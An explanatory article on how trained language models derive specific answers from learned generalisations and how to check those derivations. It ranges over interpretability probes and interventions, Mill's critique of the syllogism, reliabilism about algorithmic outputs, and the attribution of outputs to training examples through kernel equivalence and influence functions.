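# How learned models derive specific answers from what they generalised in training, and how to check them

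## What it means to derive an answer from a learned generalisation

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. They can answer questions about particular cases, including cases nobody has written about in quite those terms, because training leaves them with *learned generalisations*. These are regularities that cover many cases, such as that mammals are warm-blooded, and the model need not store them as anything like written rules. A *derivation* is the series of steps that leads from premises to a particular answer, or that somebody claims led there. Much of the difficulty in the subject arises because the claimed steps can differ from the actual ones.

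### From examples to weights

A model begins as a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations containing a very large number of adjustable values, the weights, which start out random. Text enters as tokens, meaning words or fragments of words. At every position in a training passage the model outputs a probability for each token that might come next, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error, the loss, has this form in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026):

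$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, x_t is the token at position t, and x_{<t} is all the tokens before it. The loss is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability. The training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next batch of text, over trillions of tokens.

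The formula has no term for mammals. If the text contains many sentences about warm-blooded dogs, whales and bats, training can lower the loss by adjusting the weights to store each sentence or to capture what the sentences have in common. Developers choose the procedure but not the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as parameters that implement algorithms, and notes that developers almost never understand these algorithms and don't need to.

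Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, observed memorisation and generalisation in the same experiment. They invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in a family tree, and mixed sentences about the entities' equally nonsensical properties into the ordinary training text of existing models. One property appeared with a single entity and never with its nearest relative. The models still came to give that property a higher probability for the relative than they gave to properties from other branches of the tree. This difference vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties that defined the branches. The pairs that had appeared in training kept the highest probability, so the same weights held both memorised facts and a generalisation. On identical data, larger models memorised faster and generalised less. The tree was tiny and had no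 exceptions, and giving a property a higher probability is much weaker than asserting it. Even so, next-token prediction was enough to produce a generalisation that no training sentence stated.

### From a question to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text through a stack of layers. Each token first becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every position in the text then has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds something to it. In simplified form, the account in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, comes to:

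$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The running vector after layer ℓ is the previous layer's vector plus an attention term a and a term m from a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention mainly moves information between positions. The MLP works on one position at a time, and researchers often find that it supplies stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

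Roughly, when a model answers a question about wombats, MLP layers might add information about the animal at the position of the word "wombat", attention might copy some of it to the end of the question, and the sum at that position might raise the score of "Yes". Because each component adds its own term to the sum, researchers can delete or replace one term and see how the answer changes.

The model produces one token per pass through its layers, so to write a sentence it appends each token to the text and runs again. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a *chain of thought*. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, contrast this explicit reasoning with implicit reasoning, which takes place entirely in the model's internal vectors. Written steps become part of the input for later tokens, so they can influence the answer, but the architecture doesn't guarantee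 that they do. A *rationale* is a text offered as the reason for an answer, whether it comes before or after the answer.

Much of the research on implicit reasoning uses *two-hop questions*, which require combining two facts. For example, "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" combines the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the *bridge entity*. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats each relation as a function, so that the answer is r₂(r₁(Dallas)), and leaves open whether a model computes r₁ and then r₂ or has simply stored the combined relation. The literature review in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) lists repeated findings of models that answer each single-fact question correctly but fail the question that combines them.

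### Four routes to "yes"

Suppose somebody asks a model whether a wombat is warm-blooded, and it outputs, "Wombats are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded, so yes." The model could have come to produce that sentence in at least four different ways.

- The training text contained "wombats are warm-blooded", or something near enough, and the weights return the stored answer.
- The computation goes from wombat to mammal and from mammal to warm-blooded. This makes it a small two-hop question, with "mammal" as the bridge entity.
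- The internal vector for "wombat" lies close to those for koalas, badgers and bears, and what holds of them carries over. The category of mammals plays no part.
- The internal state had already fixed the answer before the first word of explanation appeared, and the remark about mammals came afterwards. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

The last history differs from the others in that the written reasons did not affect the answer. It still overlaps with them, because something has to determine the answer early. That could be a stored fact, a resemblance, or a habit of answering yes to questions of this form.

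The four wombat models print the same sentence, so the sentence alone can't show how each model came to produce it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) takes up a distinction from cognitive science that Zenon Pylyshyn drew decades ago. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also do so with the same algorithm and functional architecture. The wombat models agree on a single question, which is less than even weak equivalence requires.

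More questions would distinguish some of these ways of reaching an answer. A model that relies on a stored sentence should do badly on a mammal that its training text never mentioned. A model that relies on resemblance should be less certain about the platypus, which lays eggs and has a bill. Asking more questions also exposes *shortcuts*, which are routes from input to answer that skip the reasoning or evidence the task was meant to require. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them; a photograph of a fish in water would be an easy test for that.

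But asking more questions is not guaranteed to reveal a model's mechanism, however many are asked. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks, one with units that feed back into each other and one that passes signals in a single direction. The two have exactly the same input–output behaviour at the delay at which they respond, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Partial access can also fail, since in the same paper substantially different mechanisms produced identical data at every sample size when one unit was left unrecorded. Language models are far larger than these networks, and a real question set will often be more revealing than this worst case.

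### Reading the inside and changing it

Researchers look inside models with two basic tools. A *probe* is a simple predictor, such as a small classifier, trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see whether the answer changes. A successful probe for "mammal" at the word "wombat" would show that the information is available there, but not that the answer depends on it.

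*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives a clear example of the two tools disagreeing. Darade and Thorat trained small transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and to output the matching digit of N written in base B. The textbook method is to divide N by B to the power D, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B. The models were right on 99.83 per cent of held-out combinations. Probes recovered the intermediate quotient almost perfectly from the position of D in the text (R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), which suggested, but did not prove, that the networks used the textbook method.

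The researchers then replaced what the answer positions received from the D position with the corresponding material from a different problem. If that material had included the quotient, changing N or B in the other problem should have affected the answer, since the quotient depends on both, but it never did. When only D differed, the answer switched to that of the other problem 99.84 per cent of the time. So the quotient was present at the D position, but the route from there to the answer carried only D. The probes had also done fairly well on some quantities before any training, which is another reason not to assume that the model uses a quantity because a probe can read it. These results concern one traced route in a small arithmetic model, but the inference they undermine is common.

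The experiment closest to the wombat case is in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024). It asked four models questions such as whether robins are daxable, given that birds are daxable. "Daxable" is a made-up word, so no model could have stored the answer. The premise came from the prompt, and only the knowledge that robins are birds came from training. Half the questions paired a category with a member and half with a non-member, and both groups included items of high and low similarity to the category. The models' answers matched category membership on 79 to 90 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Their tendency to answer yes also rose with similarity, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 on a measure fitted to human judgements.

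Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for the part of the activations that carried "B is a kind of A", and swapped its contents between questions. In 80 to 85 per cent of mixed cases, using the same measure of similarity, the swap had the effect that a category rule predicts. On a harder set of atypical members and look-alike outsiders, the figure fell to between 63 and 67 per cent. They conclude that category and resemblance are entangled inside these models. The four histories of the wombat answer are therefore idealisations, and a real model may combine two of them.

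### Three questions to ask of a derivation

A derivation is *sound* if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose a model concludes that wombats are warm-blooded because they bear live young and animals that bear live young are warm-blooded. It learned that generalisation from text about dogs, cattle and whales, not wombats, and its rationale accurately reports how it reached the answer. The derivation is still unsound, even though the answer is right, because many sharks and snakes bear live young without being warm-blooded. Checking this requires zoology and logic, but no access to the model. Accuracy on test questions is a poor substitute for this check, because the false premise gives the right answer for nearly every mammal.

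A derivation is *faithful* if it describes the computation that produced the answer. "Wombats are mammals, and mammals are warm-blooded" is sound, and other animals provide ample support for its general premise, but it is unfaithful if the model returned a stored sentence about wombats. Interventions on activations test faithfulness most directly, while probes can only suggest where to look. Controlled training also helps, because researchers who know what the training text left out can rule out a stored answer. Changes to the input can refute a claim of faithfulness. If the answer stays the same after a researcher removes or reverses evidence cited in a rationale, the answer probably did not depend on that evidence.

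The last question is whether the premises have *independent support*, meaning support that would remain if the conclusion under test were withdrawn. Wombats are the only living members of the family Vombatidae. Suppose a model's training text contained just one relevant fact about that family, that wombats are warm-blooded. The model generalises this to "all Vombatidae are warm-blooded", and its computation applies that generalisation when somebody asks about wombats. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the rationale is faithful. But without the claim about wombats, the model has no evidence for the generalisation. This is a *restating derivation*, one whose premises have no support independent of the conclusion. Whether a derivation is restating depends on the evidence available, since a zoologist who places the family among the mammals has other grounds for the same premise.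 Wombats are also mammals, so "all mammals are warm-blooded" may have a milder form of the same defect, a question John Stuart Mill raised about syllogisms in general.

To judge independent support, researchers need to know where a premise came from. They can trace an answer back to training examples or control the training text from the start. When there is a written rationale, they can also compare its wording with the question and answer. This catches a *vacuous rationale*, which combines the two without adding information. Intervening on activations doesn't help much. In the Vombatidae case, a perfect intervention would confirm that the model used the family rule to reach the answer, but it wouldn't show what the rule was based on.

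## Does a general premise already contain its conclusion?

A textbook example of deriving a conclusion from a general premise is the syllogism "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal." Mill argued in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843) that it fails as a proof, because anyone who asserts that all men are mortal has already asserted that Socrates is. Anyone who doubts that Socrates is mortal must doubt the general premise to the same degree, so the premise can't settle the doubt. This fault is traditionally called *petitio principii*, or begging the question.

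In *The Sources of Mill's View of Ratiocination and Induction*, Ducheyne and McCaskey credit George Campbell, rather than Mill, with the first clear statement of the charge that syllogisms beg the question, in 1776. They distinguish it from the complaint that a syllogism yields no new knowledge, which critics often confused with it. Begging the question concerns the order in which people come to know things. If they learn general truths from particular ones, they must know the conclusion before they can know the premise.

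Richard Whately, whose textbook revived the study of logic in Britain, had answered that reasoning makes explicit what a person has already admitted by implication. Mill praised this answer in an 1828 review but later turned against it. If you admitted the conclusion without realising it, he asked, shouldn't you have known it before you asserted the general premise? He wanted to know how a statement that covers the conclusion can count as evidence for it. He called it absurd to read him as saying that people must examine every man, past, present and future, before generalising.

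### From particulars to particulars

Mill argued that a general premise doesn't contain its conclusion. His example was the Duke of Wellington, who was still alive, so nobody could have observed his death. The evidence that Wellington would die was that John, Thomas and everybody else in earlier generations had died, and that he resembled them. "All men are mortal" records that somebody once judged this evidence good enough for any similar case. Mill compared it to an entry in a notebook, which a man may consult to recall a fact but wouldn't name as the source of his knowledge. Once he has written down the general statement, the inference is over and he only interprets the note. Mill therefore said that people draw the conclusion "according to the formula" and not from it.

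On this view, all inference goes from particular cases to other particular cases. A child who has burnt a finger avoids the candle without forming the general rule that fire burns. A new colonial governor had to preside in court without legal training, and the judge Lord Mansfield advised him to give his decisions boldly, since they would probably be right, but never to give reasons, since they would almost certainly be wrong. Mill thought past experience guided such a man directly, so any reason he gave would be post-hoc, thought up after the decision.

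Mill did not think that this made the syllogism useless. He argued that if the evidence suffices for one new case, it suffices for every case of the same description. A reasoner can therefore always put the inference in general form, and should do so when in doubt, because errors are easier to spot there. A Roman under Marcus Aurelius might have expected the emperor's son Commodus to rule justly. Had he written out the general claim that his evidence would have to support, that all Roman emperors are just, he would have thought of Nero and Domitian. Similarly, "wombats bear live young, so they are warm-blooded" relies on the premise that all animals that bear live young are warm-blooded. Stating that premise makes it easier to think of a counterexample, such as cold-blooded sharks that bear live young.

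Mill also warned that once people have forgotten the particular cases, a generalisation from too few of them becomes a fixed maxim that nobody thinks of revising. Something similar can happen with trained models, whose weights can hold a regularity without any readable record of the sentences it came from. However, some mathematical results do express a network's output as a sum over its training examples.

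### Replies to Mill

A writer in the *British Quarterly Review* objected in 1846 that people accept "all men are mortal" without having examined Socrates, or even knowing that he is a man. Mill replied that nobody had denied this, since people obviously draw conclusions about cases they haven't examined. The dispute, he said, was over whether the known cases or the general statement should count as the evidence. The reply is fair, but if people can have good grounds for the general premise before they look at Socrates, then Mill was wrong to endorse the claim that they must first be certain of every individual man.

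Edward Buckner, introducing Mill's text on the website Logic Museum in 2007, calls the argument "astonishingly bad" and offers a counterexample. An examiner who has marked a pile of anonymous papers may be certain that all the candidates passed without knowing that Susan was a candidate. The examiner can therefore be certain of the general claim without being certain that Susan passed, and the second premise, that she sat the exam, adds information. The counterexample is less effective against the charge of begging the question, because Susan's paper was in the pile, and any doubt about its mark would also cast doubt on the claim that everybody passed. The examiner learns something new about Susan from a premise that rested partly on her result, which supports the distinction that Ducheyne and McCaskey draw.

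Buckner also describes the logician Gottlob Frege's reply that "all whales are mammals" is about concepts. It means that anything that falls under the concept *whale* also falls under the concept *mammal*. It isn't about any particular whale, so it can't already include a claim about the animal in front of us. Buckner rejects part of this account. Even if Frege is right about what the sentence means, people may still know it's true from having examined whales.

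Mill's argument is weakest on where general premises come from. Godden (2017), in *Mill on logic*, takes an example from the philosopher Geoffrey Scarre. All UK citizens over 18 can vote in parliamentary elections, Jim is a UK citizen over 18, so Jim can vote. Parliament set the general premise by statute, so someone who has never heard of Jim can have good grounds for believing it after reading the statute. Facts about Jim could still cast doubt on the premise, for instance if he is in prison or sits in the House of Lords. Godden gives mathematical induction as another source of general premises. It proves a claim for every whole number, without checking each one, by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

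Mill allowed that with laws and testimony the general statement comes first, but he declined to call the step from the statute to a case like Jim's an inference, because a judge who applies a statute is interpreting what the legislator intended. The disagreement is partly about the word "inference". Whatever we call the step, a person who has read the statute and knows Jim's age and citizenship has a reason to believe that Jim can vote, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone having already checked whether he can.

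### A hundred items

Mill's charge depends, as Ducheyne and McCaskey point out, on treating a general premise as an aggregate of particular truths. A batch of 100 manufactured items is a case where that assumption plainly holds. An inspector has tested 99 of them, and all 99 passed. Suppose that each item passes independently with the same unknown probability θ, and that before testing the inspector considered every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. The probability of 99 passes in a row is θ⁹⁹, so by Bayes' rule the inspector's updated distribution for θ has density 100θ⁹⁹. The probability that the last item passes is then

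$$P(\text{last passes} \mid 99 \text{ passes}) = \int_0^1 \theta \cdot 100\,\theta^{99}\, d\theta = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.990$$

Given 99 passes, the probability that all 100 pass is also 100/101, because all 100 pass exactly when the last item does. A different prior would change the number, but the two probabilities would still be equal.

Now suppose the inspector argues that all 100 items pass, and therefore the last one does. The argument is valid, and the conclusion is probably true. But the premise goes beyond the 99 test results only in claiming that the last item passes, which is the conclusion itself. The inspector's only grounds for that claim are the 99 passes, so the general premise adds no support beyond what those passes already provide.

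Next, suppose the manufacturer certifies the whole batch because a gate at the end of the production line removes every faulty item. The inspector has studied the gate's design and calibration, neither of which involved this batch, and puts the probability that it worked at 0.95. If it worked, every item passes. If it didn't, the inspector is back with the uniform prior. Before any testing, the probabilities are

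$$P(\text{all 100 pass}) = 0.95 + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{101} \approx 0.9505$$

$$P(\text{last passes}) = 0.95 + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.975$$

| | No certificate | With the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 pass, before any test | 0.0099 | 0.9505 |
| Last item passes, before any test | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| Either claim, after 99 passes | 0.9901 | 0.999995 |

The conclusion of a valid deduction is always at least as probable as its premises taken together. Without the certificate and before any tests, this guarantees only that the last item's chance of passing is at least 1/101, which is too low a bound to be useful. With the certificate, the same deduction puts that chance above 0.95 before any tests, so the derivation now supports its conclusion. After 99 passes, the claim that every item passes and the claim that the last one passes are equally probable with or without the certificate,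 so the equality alone doesn't show whether the premise has other grounds. The certificate still matters then, because it cuts the chance that the last item fails from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 192,000.

Mill could fairly reply that the inspector could reason directly from the gate to the last item, without the general claim. But a customer who knows only that the manufacturer has certified the batch must reason from the claim about the whole batch to the item in hand.

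The evidence behind the certificate also matters. If the manufacturer based it on the same 99 tests, the inspector would be counting the same evidence twice. If the manufacturer had tested all 100 items, the certificate would inform the customer but would give the manufacturer no further reason to trust its own test of the last item.

### Containment and support

A deduction is valid when its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. In that sense the premises of every valid deduction contain its conclusion, and this is as true of the argument about Jim's vote as of the inspector's. If containment were a fault, every mathematical proof would have it. The fault Mill noticed is that the premise lacks independent support, which is a problem with the evidence for the premise, not with its logical relation to the conclusion.

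Godden describes a case from Bertrand Russell in which people have better grounds for the conclusion than for the premises. Logicians can derive 2 + 2 = 4 from axioms of symbolic logic. But Russell observed in 1907 that people are surer of the sum than of the axioms, and they tend to accept the axioms because the axioms yield results like this one. The valid proof shows that the sum follows from the axioms, but it gives hardly anyone a better reason to believe the sum.

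The rule that all Vombatidae are warm-blooded rested on wombats alone, so deriving from it that wombats are warm-blooded only restated the evidence. The rule that all mammals are warm-blooded is supported by thousands of other species, even without wombats. If zoologists had only a tally of those species, it would still be good evidence about wombats, but the general rule would add nothing to it. Zoologists also know how mammals regulate their temperature and that the group shares a common ancestry, which gives them reason to accept the general rule beyond the tally.

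A reader can't tell from a premise's logical form or wording which of these situations applies. For example, "All 100 items pass" could be based on a tally or on a certificate.

### What justifies believing a model's output

If the governor's decisions are nearly always right but his reasons are nearly always wrong, people have to decide whether to believe the decisions anyway. Users of opaque models are in much the same position. *Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. A reliabilist can therefore accept the governor's decisions and ignore his reasons.

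Durán defends a version of this view for algorithms in *Beyond transparency* and calls it computational reliabilism. On his account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. The rival view is that justification requires transparency. Somebody must show the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and the believer must have reasons to think that this was the path. Transparency in this sense amounts to a faithful derivation, whereas reliabilism doesn't require any derivation.

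The argument then depends on how we know that the algorithm is reliable. Suppose a model has answered 99 test questions correctly, and those answers are our only grounds for calling it reliable. Arguing that "the model is reliable, so its next answer is probably right" is then as idle as the inspector's argument. Durán can avoid this problem because he treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and he looks for evidence of it beyond the test score. His *reliability indicators* include validation methods and the record of similar techniques, the use of scientific theory and expert knowledge in building the system, and scrutiny by other researchers through debate and replication. He compares this to trust in a microscope, which rests partly on the laws of optics used to build it.

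Durán's main example is a system whose classifications he thinks nobody should believe. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal, using about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them showing people without convictions. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which means roughly that it would rank a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group 95 per cent of the time. (Durán reads the figure as the share of correct classifications, which is a different quantity.) When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence against overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training data. Durán denies that any of this justifies believing that a given person is a criminal. Criminality is a social and legal category,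 and the system had no connection to what lawyers, psychologists and social scientists know about it.

He adds that transparency wouldn't help, since defending an output by citing the functions that produced it is circular. This goes too far, because someone who inspects the network can compare its workings with outside knowledge. Finding that it responded to, say, the style of the photographs would be a good reason to reject its outputs. Durán partly concedes this in a footnote. But he is right that a faithful account of how a network reached an answer can leave the answer unsupported.

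The example is also a problem for his own definition, because a system with such a high score would seem to produce true outputs most of the time. His best reply would be that a score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence that the system tends to be right elsewhere, and he does doubt that it would be as accurate on larger and more diverse data. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a similar problem. It succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

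Duede (2022) describes the tension this creates for science: deep learning systems predict and classify with superhuman skill, but their opacity seems to limit how well anyone can understand why they give their outputs. A model's success on held-out data is evidence that its next output is correct, provided that output concerns the same kind of data. Scientists in most disciplines want more than that before they accept a claim.

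One remedy is to take suggestions from the model and find the support elsewhere. In a 2021 paper, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. Its accuracy of about 0.78 persuaded them that a connection existed, and they identified the three geometric quantities that contributed most to the predictions. Their first conjecture failed on knots that they had constructed to test it. They then proved a refined version, and that proof is valid regardless of where the idea came from.

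Even a process that nearly always gives true outputs may be a poor basis for decisions about people. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people have implicitly adopted reliabilism about machine learning, and that it doesn't supply the moral justification that some uses require. They call for robust human processes as a moral "wrapper" around the outputs. A defendant, for example, may have a right to hear the reasons for a decision and contest them, which a high accuracy rate doesn't provide. But moral justification can't replace epistemic justification, because a common moral complaint about algorithmic decisions is that the algorithms don't work well enough.

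Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, keep computational reliabilism but include the person reading the screen in the process that has to be reliable, because that person forms the belief. If a robot's display labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may be certain that it is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of an unreliable process for the novice and a reliable one for the developer. Schmidt and Blatt apply this to a rescue robot that maps radiation. The map is currently designed for radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

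They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes. Suppose somebody with a cheque to deposit passes a crowded bank on a Friday, remembers that it usually opens on Saturdays, and goes home. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, many people would say that this person knows the bank will be open. If being late would be disastrous, they would want the person to check. Philosophers call this effect of stakes on knowledge *pragmatic encroachment*. Some reject it, and can reply that high stakes change what a person ought to do but not what the person knows.

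Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves. Schmidt and Blatt propose that they rely on certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to public criticism. Certifiers need a "construction model" from the developers, which lists the main components and design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. This requires some transparency, though far less than a full account of each output. For the user, the certifier's approval has the same role as the manufacturer's certificate for the batch, and its value likewise depends on the evidence behind it. A certifier who studies how a system works and tries it out with its intended users gives them new grounds for belief, while one who merely repeats the developer's test scores gives them the same 99 results again.

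## Tracing an answer back to training examples

A model's weights don't record which training examples an answer rests on, so anyone who wants to know has to reconstruct the connection. One approach divides the output into contributions from the training examples. Another estimates how the output would change if developers retrained the model without a particular example. The two approaches can disagree completely, even about a model with a single weight.

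### An output as a sum over examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a result about gradient descent, the usual procedure for lowering the loss. Let f(x) be the model's output on input x, w its weights, and ℓ the loss on one training example, which has input x_i and correct answer y_i. The proof assumes steps so small that training becomes a continuous flow:

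$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_i \nabla_w\, \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The gradient, written ∇_w, lists the rates at which a quantity changes as each weight increases. The weights affect the loss on example i only through the output f(x_i), so by the chain rule the gradient of that loss is ℓ′_i ∇_w f(x_i), where ℓ′_i is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. If the loss is half the squared error, ℓ′_i is the error, f(x_i) − y_i.

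Now take a new input x, the query. Its output changes during training only because the weights change, so the chain rule applies again:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_i \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x,x_i), \qquad K_t(x,x_i) = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x_i)$$

K_t is large and positive when the same changes to the weights would raise the output on both inputs. In that case, correcting the model on example i also moves its answer to the query. Adding up these changes from the start of training to time T gives

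$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) - \sum_i \int_0^T \ell'_i(t)\, K_t(x,x_i)\, dt$$

The trained model's output for a query is its initial output plus one term per training example. Each term is the example's error, with its sign reversed, multiplied by the similarity between the example's gradient and the query's, accumulated along the training path.

This resembles a *kernel machine*, an older kind of model that stores its training examples and compares each new input with them. Its output is a constant b plus a sum of terms a_i K(x, x_i), where the kernel K measures similarity and a_i is the weight of example i. To put his sum into this form, Domingos used the gradient similarity added up over training as the kernel and an average of −ℓ′_i as the weight a_i. He concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that memorises data and predicts by similarity.

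### A model with one weight

Suppose f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0, and the training examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). The gradient of f at x is x itself, so the similarity between the query x = 3 and the two examples is 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6 throughout training. The weight follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (2-w)\cdot 1 + (4-2w)\cdot 2 = 5(2-w), \qquad w(t) = 2 - 2e^{-5t}$$

The errors, with their signs reversed, are therefore 2e^{−5t} and 4e^{−5t}, and the two examples contribute

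$$\int_0^\infty 2e^{-5t}\cdot 3\,dt = 1.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^\infty 4e^{-5t}\cdot 6\,dt = 4.8$$

The prediction is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6. The second example contributes four times as much because its error is always twice as large and its gradient is twice as similar to the query's. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) showed that the formula is exact for linear regression at any step size, so the steps don't need to be tiny here.

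But the trained model stores only the weight 2, not the two examples, and it answers by multiplying 3 by 2. We can correctly describe its output as the rule y = 2x applied to 3, which is how the model computes it, or as 1.2 from one example plus 4.8 from the other, which reflects how training produced the weight. Because the theorem covers every differentiable model trained in this way, we can't use it to distinguish models that follow rules from models that match cases. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes a similar point about kernel predictions, which can be computed either by comparing the input with the training data or by running a trained linear model. It adds that networks of realistic width behave qualitatively differently.

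Testing a model far from its training examples is more informative. Courtois and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 64 positions, two of them marked, to report whether the middle position lay between the marks. Matching each string to its nearest neighbour fails on this task, because strings at the same distance can need opposite answers. After training on 1,024 examples, the network was right on all 2,016 possible strings. The researchers also trained a larger network to fill in the outlines of shapes. Its output overlapped with the correct answer by 99.80 per cent on test shapes, but by only 51 per cent on a much more convoluted shape.

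Courtois and colleagues take the second result as support for the view that networks only interpolate between known cases. However, the theorem describes plain gradient descent, which they used to train the successful network, and doesn't cover the more complicated optimiser they used for the failed one. Since the theorem is compatible with a perfect general solution, it can't explain why the failed network didn't find one.

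### Is it really a kernel machine?

In an ordinary kernel machine, a_i and b are fixed once training ends, but in the theorem they depend on the query, as Domingos acknowledged. Each a_i averages the example's errors over training, giving more weight to the moments when the example's gradient was most similar to the query's, and b is the untrained network's output for that query. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that the result is an ensemble of kernel machines, with no single kernel to analyse.

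*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) offers a repair. If the sign of each ℓ′_i never changes during training, every a_i can be fixed at +1 or −1, with the size of the error moved into the kernel. The one-weight model meets this condition, because both outputs stay too low until training ends. The supposed kernel is then 0.4 x x_i², which gives a similarity of 1.6 between a query of 1 and a training input of 2, but 0.8 between a query of 2 and a training input of 1. This function is not a kernel, because a kernel must be symmetric. Bell and colleagues raise the same objection to the repair in general.

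The assumption of tiny steps is also unrealistic. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for finite steps, with an error of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. For their network with the two marks, which took 10,000 steps of size 0.1, that sum is 100, so the bound guarantees very little. Bell and colleagues found that finite steps cause significant errors in practice. They remove these errors by following the query's gradient along the straight line between successive settings of the weights, while holding the training gradients fixed during each step. For classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, this gives an exact kernel machine if the untrained network gives the same output for every input. However, the kernel treats training points differently from all others and may jump between neighbouring inputs.

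Developers of large models also train on random batches of data and use optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the theorem to these methods, but only for the expected output, which is the average over random choices of batches. The output of the particular model a user questions may differ from that average. Guo and colleagues interpret their result as showing that a network stores its training examples in a kind of memory and retrieves them by similarity. The one-weight model fits this description too, if the number 2 counts as a memory of two examples.

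### Leaving an example out

Although (2, 4) is credited with 4.8, removing it from training would not change the prediction of 6, because the model still reaches w = 2 when trained on (1, 2) alone. Removing only (1, 2) would not change the prediction either, but removing both examples would leave it at 0.

*Influence functions*, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example. The direct method would be to delete a document, retrain the model and compare, which is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents. An influence function instead calculates how the trained weights would shift if one document counted very slightly more, and how that shift would change some quantity f, such as the log-probability of an answer:

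$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(w^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, w^*)$$

From right to left in the formula, ∇L(x, w*) is the gradient of the loss on document x at the final weights w*. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction, and the weights shift less where it curves more. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H gives the shift in the weights, and multiplying by ∇f converts that shift into a change in f. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient.

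Changing the second example to (2, 5) gives it a non-zero influence in the one-weight model, because no single weight then fits both examples. The best weight is now 2.4 and the prediction at 3 is 7.2. The Hessian is 1² + 2² = 5, the second example's gradient is (4.8 − 5) × 2 = −0.4, and the prediction's gradient is 3. The influence is therefore 3 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.24, which suggests that deleting the example would lower the prediction by 0.24. Retraining without the example lowers the prediction by 1.2, from 7.2 to 6. The estimate is poor because the deleted example supplied four-fifths of the Hessian. In a model trained on millions of documents, one document supplies a tiny fraction, so this particular error matters much less.

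Large models introduce other errors into the estimate. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute directly. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds the matrix from much smaller pieces. They estimated these pieces from 100,000 documents, treated the layers as independent, and included only the MLP weights, holding the attention weights fixed. The formula itself also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks.

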